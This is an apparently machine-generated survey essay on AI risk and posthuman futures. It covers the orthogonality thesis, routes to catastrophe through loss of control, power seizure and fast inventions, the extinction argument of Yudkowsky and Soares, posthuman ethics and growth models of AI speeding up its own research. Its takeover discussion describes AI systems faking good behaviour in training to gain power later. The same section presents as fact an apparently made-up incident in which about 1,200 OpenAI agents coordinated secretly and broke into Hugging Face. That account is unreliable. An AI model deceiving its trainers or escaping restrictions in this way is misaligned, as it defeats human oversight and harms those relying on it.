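A program that designs drugs might score molecules by how safe they are. If someone reversed the score, the same program would search for the most poisonous molecules without needing any new knowledge of chemistry.

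Bostrom generalised this in his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). There are exceptions in extreme cases. A mind too simple to understand prime numbers can't have a goal about them, and a machine whose main goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood what is right would want to do it. Yudkowsky hoped in 1998 that this would be true of a superintelligence but later abandoned the idea. A con artist can understand how much a victim will suffer and use that knowledge to choose what to say. So even if moral questions have true answers, a machine might know them without wanting to act on them.

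The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a dangerous goal is. Engineers don't choose goals at random. They train today's systems on human writing and then reward behaviour that people like. But the thesis does mean that nobody can assume a machine will be kind just because it is clever.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could lead to disaster, only one of which requires machines with bad aims.

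People could lose control of the machines. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice faults and might lose the skill to correct them. A system with aims its makers didn't intend could then pass those aims on to its successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a clever system might behave well during training because it expected to gain power later, in which case its makers could learn little from its good behaviour. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests communicated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI systems well below superintelligence can escape their restrictions, though it was far from an irreversible takeover.

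A few people could also use obedient machines to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a dictator with an automated army would not need them. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk of losing control of it but could increase the risk of such a seizure. Rival states might also attack early if they feared that one country was about to gain a permanent lead.

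Finally, dangerous inventions could arrive faster than defences. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. To show how such a pace would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

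Chan and colleagues also give reasons why things might go better. Machines might become superhuman in a few fields long before they surpassed humans in general, which would give people time to prepare. They could speed up safety research as well as weapons research, and if many countries had similar systems, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead. The need for slow experiments could also delay dangerous technologies.

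Despite his hopes for medicine, Amodei wrote in a later essay on the risks that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether our institutions were mature enough to use it (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### The argument for near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that loss of control would almost certainly kill everyone.

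They begin with how companies make AI. Developers train a modern system until it behaves well, rather than writing its aims into it. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Their example is the human taste for sweet food, which natural selection favoured because sugar supplies energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence could likewise end up wanting something that only resembled what its makers intended, and the easiest way to get it might not include people.

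From there the argument follows Omohundro's. Whatever its goals, the machine would gather resources, and people would be in its way or might build a rival to it. People could expect to lose a conflict with it, even if nobody could say how it would win. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. The two therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

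Critics doubt that a machine's strange aims would lead to human extinction. People now use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, so a machine that could gather energy in space could spare humanity while giving up very little, and it might do so if it cared about people even slightly. A defender can answer that this slight concern might be for something other than people as they are, just as people were fond enough of wolves to keep them but bred them into lapdogs.

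The deeper disagreement is about whether engineers can learn in time. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will show many of the same faults while people can still correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that cannot overpower people has never had to choose whether to do so, so success with weaker systems proves little. They are right that no earlier test can fully reproduce that choice, and their argument makes extinction a serious possibility. But near-certainty of extinction is hard to justify, because the evidence that would show how a superintelligence behaves doesn't exist yet.

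### The argument that institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they disagree that this will determine what happens to society. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than the machines' abilities will.

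They use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that a superintelligence would overcome obstacles easily. They find it among the heads of AI companies who promise a century of progress in a few years, and among some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make technology fit around them. One example they give is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

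In medicine, for example, an enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently.

Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had set out much of this view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and rejected the habit of treating it like a separate species. The history of electric power gives their view some support. American factory owners began to buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their factories around the motors.

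They also question how much of AI research machines can do. AI has improved very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for uses that need other people's agreement. A hospital cannot treat patients with a drug that regulators have not approved, however clever its inventor. The argument is weaker inside an AI company, where developers can use new tools the same day they build them, and weaker still for attacks, because criminals don't need approval to release a virus or break into a bank. To counter attacks, Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect powerful AI to be widely available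 whatever companies do, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and recover from it. Resilience would help a great deal against criminals, but it might not be enough against a machine that could find a way around each new defence.

### What would tell the two views apart

Open-ended research would give better evidence in this dispute than test scores, which both sides expect to rise. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer systems. If the systems' papers keep failing while scores on checkable tasks rise, the group's doubts about automated research will look justified. If expert reviewers start to accept the papers regularly, the case for an intelligence explosion will be stronger, though society might still be slow to use the results.

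Measuring the delay between an invention and its use would test the claim about society more directly. Suppose AI becomes far better at designing drugs over the next five years. If the wait from a promising molecule to an approved medicine fell only from ten years to nine, that would support Kapoor and colleagues. If it fell to two years under the same rules, because the drugs worked so well that small trials were enough, intelligence alone would have removed the obstacle. If it fell that far only after governments changed the rules, that would also support Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for such changes.

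Harm needs a separate test, because AI may cause it even if institutions don't adopt the technology. Investigators could compare how quickly attackers use a new AI ability with how quickly hospitals, banks and governments protect themselves against it. Resilience will look like a good plan if defenders keep up as AI improves. If they fall further behind, slow institutions will be a source of danger as well as delaying the benefits.

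Results from weaker systems would not settle the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, which concerns a machine able to overpower everyone. Failures in those systems could support it, especially if the systems hid their aims or if faults that engineers had corrected returned as the systems grew more capable. If corrections kept working over several large increases in ability, that would be a reason to think the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but they could still say that the decisive test had not happened.

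## Whether posthuman lives can be described or judged (2008 to 2025)

It is harder to judge whether a life no human has ever lived would be worth living than to judge a cured disease or a stolen election, which happen to people like us. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argued that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman. He set aside whether this was possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

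### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond well to events and other people.

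Having one of these is enough to count as posthuman. A plumber who stayed fit and sharp until she was 400 would qualify, and her customers would have no trouble understanding her. The definition therefore covers some lives that are easy to describe.

Bostrom imagines becoming posthuman gradually. At first your knee stops hurting, you remember names and you hear more structure in music. By your 170th birthday you speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts ordinary people can't have. The music you like is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. He admits that our ability to imagine such a life in detail "trails off" beyond this point.

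Bostrom mainly argues that people who already have a lot of some capacity are the best judges of whether more would be good. In one survey, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said it would be worth giving up smoking, alcohol and stress, and watching their diet, to live that long. Bostrom suspects that the second question felt more like a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and the people who spoke for them had expected them to give up much more. Gifted musicians also seem at least as keen to improve as less gifted ones. Bostrom thinks it would be odd if extra ability stopped being valuable exactly where the human range happens to end.

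This is good evidence that younger people underestimate how good life is for the very old. It is much weaker evidence about minds far outside the human range, since a swimmer who prefers water at 25°C to 15°C shouldn't expect to like it even more at 80°C. Bostrom also concedes that the best musicians may be the people who most wanted to be good at music in the first place.

He adds an argument from ignorance. Posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, so he sees no reason to suppose that all the best ways fall within our small part of the range. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley, whose members have never seen the plains and lakes beyond the ridge. The argument reasonably supports his modest claim that some posthuman lives would be very good. But the larger range presumably also includes more lives that are terrible, and the argument doesn't help anyone tell which choices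 would lead to good lives and which to terrible ones.

Becoming posthuman might not be good for the person who changes, even if the new life is a very good one. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. But if Bloggs turned into Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, so there would be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom thinks people could avoid this by changing slowly, choosing each step freely, and keeping their memories, friends and old abilities. He points out that children change enormously as they grow up and nobody considers this a misfortune. The comparison is convincing for a change of about that size, but twenty such changes in a row might leave very little of the original person.

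### Agar on what people would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar approves of moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or near the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) gives Agar's examples of the limits: Albert Einstein's intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

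In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, Agar based this on "species-relativism". The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) quotes the main passage, which makes roughly this argument:

1. Members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another.
2. Radical enhancement is likely to create beings who are no longer human.
3. Humans may therefore rightly consider posthuman lives inferior and refuse to become posthuman, even if posthumans would be delighted with their lives.

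Agar also argues that people can't accurately imagine what radically enhanced beings do, and are right to take no interest in it. A club runner watching a marathon, for example, has some idea how the leaders feel in the last few miles. If somebody ran it in five minutes without tiring, she would feel no kinship with him.

*Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that this argument covers only the goods internal to an activity, such as the experience of running. Radical enhancement could also bring external goods, which Agar considers separately. If enhanced scientists cured a disease, patients would value the cure without knowing what it was like to discover it.

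Blackford doubts that species matter here. Agar follows biologists who define a species by which animals can breed with one another. By that definition, a woman who never aged would still be human if she could have children with an ordinary man, yet she might lose everything Agar worries about people losing. Blackford adds that human values vary widely and may include a wish to escape human limits.

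He seems right about this. Agar's better argument, which doesn't depend on species, is that enhancement can change the standards people use to judge it. Someone may be delighted afterwards only because she has stopped caring about what she gave up.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

Bostrom and Agar mostly discuss people who improve themselves. The philosopher David Roden wanted an account that would also cover posthumans made entirely by machines. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), he defends "speculative posthumanism", the claim that descendants of current humans could stop being human through a history of technical alteration. He claims only that such beings are possible. An IEET review of his later book contrasts speculative posthumanism with transhumanism, which favours using technology to make people live longer, think better and feel happier.

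Roden builds his definition of a posthuman from three ideas.

The "Wide Human" is the whole network of people and the things they live with, including tools, languages, cities, laws and domestic animals. People and the rest of the network depend on each other. A financial market would soon stop without people, and nobody can do long division without learning a method and a system of numerals. Something belongs to the Wide Human, as a toothbrush or a pet pig does, for as long as it relies on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it.

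"Wide descent" is descent through technology. Something is a wide descendant if it comes from a process involving technology and its cause was either part of the network or an earlier wide descendant. A child from a gene-edited embryo, an emulation and an AI system designed by another AI system would all count.

A wide descendant becomes posthuman through "disconnection", which happens if and only if technical alteration has caused it, or an ancestor of it, to stop belonging to the Wide Human. Roden describes such things as having gone "feral". In *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018), he explains that they must also be agents, because otherwise every discarded phone would be posthuman.

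The table compares how the two definitions classify some invented cases.

| Case | Bostrom | Roden |
|---|---|---|
| A plumber who stays fit until 400 | Posthuman | Not posthuman |
| A superintelligent program that needs people to supply its chips and electricity | Posthuman | Not posthuman |
| Short-lived, slow-witted robots on an asteroid that copy themselves and set their own aims | Not posthuman | Posthuman |
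| A superintelligence that runs its own mines and factories and needs nothing from people | Posthuman | Posthuman |

Roden's definition is about independence, so it fits the last step of the four-step claim, in which humans stop shaping events. Bostrom's definition fits the previous step, in which superintelligence appears.

Roden avoids saying what humans essentially are. If humans had an essence, such as the ability to make their own choices, people could judge each kind of posthuman by which essential property it had lost. Roden thinks science does not support such essences, since biologists can explain species as populations that split apart. He also expects some changes to be neither gains nor losses overall. For example, posthumans might share thoughts directly in a form unlike language, but lose the ability to hold a belief that a sentence could express.

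### The posthuman impasse

Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, argued that people who promote powerful technologies have a duty to assess what those technologies may produce, but that posthumans might be too strange to assess. Such people would then have a duty "to evaluate the unevaluable". He called this the "posthuman impasse".

His 2013 paper describes two responses. "Accounting" means assessing the lives of the posthumans we might create, which may be impossible. "Discounting" means considering only the effects on humans and slightly enhanced humans, which is irresponsible if our own work creates posthumans.

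Judging posthuman lives is hard because the usual moral standards may not apply. We normally ask whether a being can suffer and whether it can run its own life. Vinge had suggested that some posthuman minds might have no lasting self, in which case there might be no answer to whether their lives were going well.

Roden mentions *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross in which trading programs replace conscious people and grind up inhabited planets for material. Stross can make this future dreadful simply by writing it that way. Roden thinks that people facing real posthumans could be less sure that the future was dreadful, and that we can't assume a world with only posthumans would be worse than one with only humans.

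The impasse is smaller than that suggests. The inhabitants of those planets would lose their lives, and they could judge this to be terrible without understanding the programs at all. The impasse applies only to the overall judgment, because they might be unable to say whether the programs' existence had some value that made up for the deaths.

### Waiting until posthumans exist

Roden denies that posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle, because that would be true only if a fixed human essence limited what humans can understand. Disconnection might happen gradually, and some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways and act as interpreters.

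But he doesn't think anyone can work out in advance what posthumans would be like. He expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from how the process starts. People have to let the process run once, after which they may be able to predict similar cases. He concludes that if we have a duty to assess posthumans, we have an interest in making or becoming them.

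To the objection that people should avoid doing anything that might end in catastrophe, Roden replies that a very strict rule of precaution defeats itself, because it would forbid every choice with uncertain long-term effects, including the choice to give up a technology. A more sensible rule would require some evidence of danger first, and he thinks this evidence will appear only when a technology is close to causing disconnection. In the same way, nobody reading the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege could have foreseen what computers would do to the world.

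Roden's reply doesn't deal with the possibility that disconnection is irreversible. Suppose that creating posthumans has a 90 per cent chance of a good result worth 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth minus 1,000. If nobody can undo it, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91.

If people could notice a disaster early and reverse it at a total cost of 1 point, the expected value would be

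0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether people can still act on what they learn. A posthuman in Roden's sense already functions outside the human network, so people would have little reason to expect that they could bring it back under control, and nobody would be left to evaluate it if it killed everyone.

His argument supports research up to the point where people can recognise the danger, but not beyond it, because he claims that the evidence appears just before disconnection, when people could still stop.

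Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with a review after each step, which keeps more of the early steps reversible. This approach would work less well if disconnection were as unpredictable as Roden thinks, because people might learn nothing about the eleventh step from ten safe ones. Some of the risk may still be foreseeable. For instance, Omohundro's argument gives people a reason to expect a machine with an open-ended goal to compete with them for resources, whatever its inner life is like.

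By 2018 Roden had weakened his own solution. *Disconnection at the Limit* describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change any part of its structure as finely as it likes without losing this ability. Roden assumes that nobody can work out a mind's beliefs from its physical state. The agent could then never tell what it would believe or want after its next change, so the ideas of belief and desire would be useless to it. Humans might be unable to interpret it or even recognise it as an agent. He presents this agent as an ideal limit that may be impossible in our world. But if something came close, people could create a posthuman and still be unable to assess it.

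He also sees a political difficulty. People can't be fully informed when they debate whether to become posthuman, because they could get the missing information only by making the change, which would also alter who was there to decide.

### Nagel and Paul on experience

The impasse combines several different failures of understanding. Philosophers have studied these separately, mostly without posthumans in mind.

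In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel argued that people can't know what it is like for a bat to find insects by listening for echoes. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but you learn only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat. Learning more about the bat's ears and brain doesn't help.

Nagel's argument is about imagination and hardly affects the other three senses of "intelligible". Zoologists can predict that a bat will swerve around a wire and explain how it detected the wire. They can also judge that a bat with a broken wing is badly off. So people may be able to judge some posthuman lives without imagining them, provided those lives contain something familiar such as pain. This would not help people judge an emotion that humans have never felt. Bostrom compares our position to that of a small child who can't see why adults make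 such a fuss about romantic love.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul considers how to choose whether to have an experience that you can't imagine. She describes experiences that teach you something you can learn only by having them and that also change the standards by which you judge them. In her best-known example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that you can't understand until you try. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because becoming a vampire may have made them like being one.

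People facing such a choice don't know what the new life would be like, or whether to judge it by their present values or their later ones. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally if their aim is to discover what it is like. Her suggestion resembles Roden's and has the same weakness when the choice is irreversible. It also works best for someone who is choosing only for herself, because people the choice would harm, such as a vampire's future victims, can object to it without knowing what the new life is like.

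Blackford replies that people make transformative choices all the time, such as having children or training as doctors. But a medical student can watch doctors at work and ask them about the job, while the first radically enhanced person would have nobody to learn from. Blackford calls this choice "doubly unknown". The lack of people to learn from would ease as more people made the change, but Paul's problem of which values to use would remain.

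### McGinn, Davidson and Deutsch on explanation

Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may be unable to answer some questions. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never give it an understanding of that thing. A monkey can learn that a switch turns on a lamp, for example, but it will never understand electrons. McGinn thought humans might be closed in the same way to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

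Closure rules out explanation but not prediction, since the monkey can predict what the lamp will do. Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't understand the question about electrons, while humans can ask how brains produce consciousness. This weakens the comparison, though people can ask questions they will never answer.

McGinn's idea creates a problem for Roden, who rejected in-principle limits on human understanding because they would require a human essence. The way dogs' brains happen to work is enough to make them incapable of algebra, whether or not dogs have an essence. Roden accepts that posthumans might baffle anyone whose mind had not changed as much as theirs, which may be equivalent to an in-principle limit for people who stay as they are.

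Donald Davidson argued for the opposite conclusion in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), that no way of thinking could be wholly untranslatable into ours. If a stranger makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, you start to treat the sound as a word by assuming that the stranger sees the rabbit too and is mostly right about what is there. Davidson thought that if you could never match any of a creature's signals to anything in this way, you would have no reason to call them a language.

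This is a strong argument against the idea that we could recognise posthuman thought and yet understand none of it, but it allows that we might fail to understand a great deal. Nagel later imagined a world in which everyone's mind stopped developing at the age of nine. Its inhabitants could translate much of what a visiting physicist said, but they could not follow the theory of relativity, even though it would still be true.

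We can also have good evidence that something is a language before translating any of it. Scholars agree that Linear A, from ancient Crete, is writing, although nobody has deciphered it. If machines exchanged signals and then built a bridge together from opposite banks, people would reasonably suspect that the signals meant something.

Davidson's conclusion doesn't offer much protection either. Roden notes that Davidson also thought having beliefs depends on having a shared language. A posthuman without language might then have no beliefs to translate, but it could still act in ways that harm people.

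David Deutsch is the most optimistic of the five. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that humans are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that anyone can explain. A child from ancient Athens knew nothing about electricity but, with the same brain, could have learned about it in a modern school. He thinks other minds could have more speed or memory than ours but could not understand more deeply, and that people can add speed and memory with computers.

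His argument about explanation is close to Hanson's threshold. The difficulty is again time, because a posthuman's honest explanation of one decision might take more than a human lifetime to read. A summary might help, but the reader would have to trust whoever wrote it. Even a complete explanation might not tell the reader whether the decision was good.

McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether there is any limit to what human minds can understand, and no experiment has settled the matter. Their views may lead to similar advice for someone who has to decide within a few years whether to create posthumans, because an explanation found after the decision would be of little use.

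### Descriptions that nobody can fill in

Much of what people write about posthumans describes them by comparison, like Bostrom's music that surpasses Mozart. Nobody knows what that music would sound like, so it is fair to ask whether the description has any content.

Bostrom's description of a new kind of music gives a little information about it. A woman blind from birth can know that red is the colour of ripe tomatoes and stop lights, and that it differs from green. She can use these facts correctly and notice when someone gets them wrong. Similarly, Bostrom's description implies that listeners who knew both the new music and ours would prefer the new music, and this could turn out to be false. A description is empty if nothing that happened could count against it, as when someone says only that posthumans will be "beyond our concepts".

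A description of a posthuman life can therefore be informative without giving us enough information to judge that life. From the phrase "a new emotion of enormous value", we learn that those who feel the emotion will treasure it, but addicts treasure their drugs too. To decide whether posthumans would be right to treasure the emotion, we would need to know how it affects the rest of their lives.

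Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's latest book on the subject proposes a tougher test, which is whether anyone could write a story about such people that outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful. This is useful for checking whether a writer has thought about how the parts of a world fit together. But it mainly tests imagination, and people can write convincing stories about time travel without showing that time travel is possible. A good life might also fail the test because it makes a dull story.

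### Deep Utopia

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks what would give life a point if people built superintelligence safely and used it well. In that world, human effort would no longer serve any practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", and people could reshape human nature as they liked.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* that is also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. "Shallow redundancy" means that machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks people could cope by learning to use their leisure well. "Deep redundancy" means that people have no practical reason to do anything else themselves either. For example, they would not need to go to the gym if tiny robots could exercise their muscles while they slept, or to study French if an AI could edit it into their brains.

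Bostrom's first answers are pleasure and beauty, which could be far more intense than any available now. People could also take on "artificial purpose", meaning challenges that an AI designs for them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of climbing Everest, where arriving by helicopter already doesn't count. If people want their efforts to matter to someone else, one person could arrange to be sad unless another reached the summit. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and prefers the suggestion that only you can fulfill your grandmother's wish for her descendants to remember her.

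The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would reward whoever missed the fewest training sessions. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the technology doesn't work and climbers can die, which would restore the uncertainty, but by suspending the utopia.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that these lives would lack something on a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh the different goods against each other. Readers may know that a life contains enormous pleasure and little achievement, and still have no way to decide whether it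 is better than their own. More information about the future wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from existing disagreement about how much pleasure is worth compared with achievement, not from the strangeness of the life.

In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom's book is about how creatures much like Bostrom would live in such a world, when it would be more interesting to know what far more capable creatures would do. He thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He also expects values to change, and notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having a vast number of descendants, which mattered greatly to many people in the past.

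Hanson's forecast seems at least as plausible as a future of contented humans with today's tastes. Even so, people today aren't necessarily wrong to judge the future by their own values, since they have to choose now and have no others to use. But he is right that *Deep Utopia* is easiest to follow where its inhabitants are least posthuman. Any tea drinker can form an opinion about Bostrom's suggestion that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier. Hardly anyone could form an opinion about art made for a mind as far beyond ours as Shakespeare's was beyond a tree frog's.

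## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research (2025 to 2026)

AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. This is one of the steps that might lead to posthuman life, and researchers can now measure it. Economists, AI companies and outside evaluators have tried to find out how much this speeds up progress and whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

### Why machine workers matter in growth theory

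Ideas differ from most other goods because any number of people can use the same one. Each farmer needs a plough, but they can all use the same improved design. For most of history, better techniques fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that over the past million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as in the 1960 population curve.

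Falling birth rates broke the loop, so new ideas no longer led to more researchers. In 1995 another economist, Charles Jones, published a model in which ideas also get harder to find. In this model, percentage growth slows every year if the number of researchers is fixed, and stays steady only if that number keeps growing.

AI could restore the loop because an artificial researcher is a product of research. If someone finds a way to run it on half the computing power, the same data centre can run twice as many copies the next day.

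### The growth model

Jones's central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

In models of AI research, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt for how fast it rises, and L for the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

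The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns are 1.5, so if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, A eventually grows by about 6 per cent a year.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

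dA/dt = δC^λ A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

If computing power stays fixed and p is above 1, the percentage growth rate of A rises as A rises. The solution is

A(t) = A₀[1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1)),

where A₀ is the starting efficiency and g the starting growth rate. A becomes infinite when the expression in square brackets reaches zero, which happens at t = 1/[g(p − 1)].

Chan and colleagues cite estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, or roughly sixfold a year. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 6, or about 1.8 per year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2, and the blow-up comes after 1/(1.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 years.

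The table compares this case with steady sixfold growth.

| Years after full automation | Efficiency with steady growth | Efficiency with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 | 550 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 82,000 |
| 2.8 | About 150 | Infinite |

After a year the efficiencies differ by only about half, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

The exponent p and the returns λ/β both exceed 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so either is enough to tell whether the model blows up. The time until the blow-up depends on p and the starting growth rate. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, the returns would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.02 and the blow-up would take 28 years. The two quantities are easy to confuse because Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, while Chan and colleagues write r for λ/β.

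The model also assumes that research starts at today's pace when AI takes it over completely. Millions of artificial researchers would presumably raise that pace immediately, unless they had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

### Ord's corrections

Ord's paper of August 2026 shows that the form of this equation is too restrictive. When growth in A depends on a fixed power of A, any growth faster than every exponential must also reach infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow A to grow that fast and still be finite at every date.

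| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.2 | Hyperbolically | Yes |

Ord thinks the A log A case could arise if A were the number of artificial researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they could learn from one another. If A starts at 10 and time is measured in suitable units, A reaches about 520 after one unit, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it stays finite at every date.

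His larger correction concerns the generation time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to train a model before it can use it. If every round takes three months, a year contains only four rounds. If A starts at 10 and each round squares it, A reaches 10¹⁶ after a year. That is very fast growth, but A can't become infinite in four finite steps.

Ord proves that a blow-up in such a model requires generation times that shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and gains that add up without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no blow-up, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a blow-up even when the gains shrink as 1/n.

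Generation times probably can't shrink that far. Ord notes that some loops, such as rewriting the software that gives a model its tools, may take seconds. He expects a loop like that to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

He therefore expects growth to speed up while machines replace people and shorten each round, then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally to level off. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of a fixed delay in a similar model. The delay keeps A from becoming infinite, but growth would still be hard to manage. With a delay of three months and returns of about 1.39, the logarithm of A doubles roughly every six months, so if A had risen a thousandfold, it would have risen a millionfold six months later and a trillionfold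 six months after that.

Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

Finally, the model describes gains in efficiency, not intelligence. If A is the number of researchers a data centre can run, the model describes a growing number of equally able workers. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, because the workers could also try to design cleverer successors. But even with unlimited efficiency, AI might still be weak at tasks whose results nobody can score automatically.

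### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so p is about 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months of full automation.

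The estimates of returns are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Li and colleagues fitted an illustrative distribution to the first interval and found a 74 per cent chance that the returns exceed 1. If they do, the median time to the model's blow-up is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years.

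An average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. Rapid growth in computing power over the same period may explain this. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimated returns too high.

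Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Their estimates cover the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running one. Most such estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training, so the true returns could be higher.

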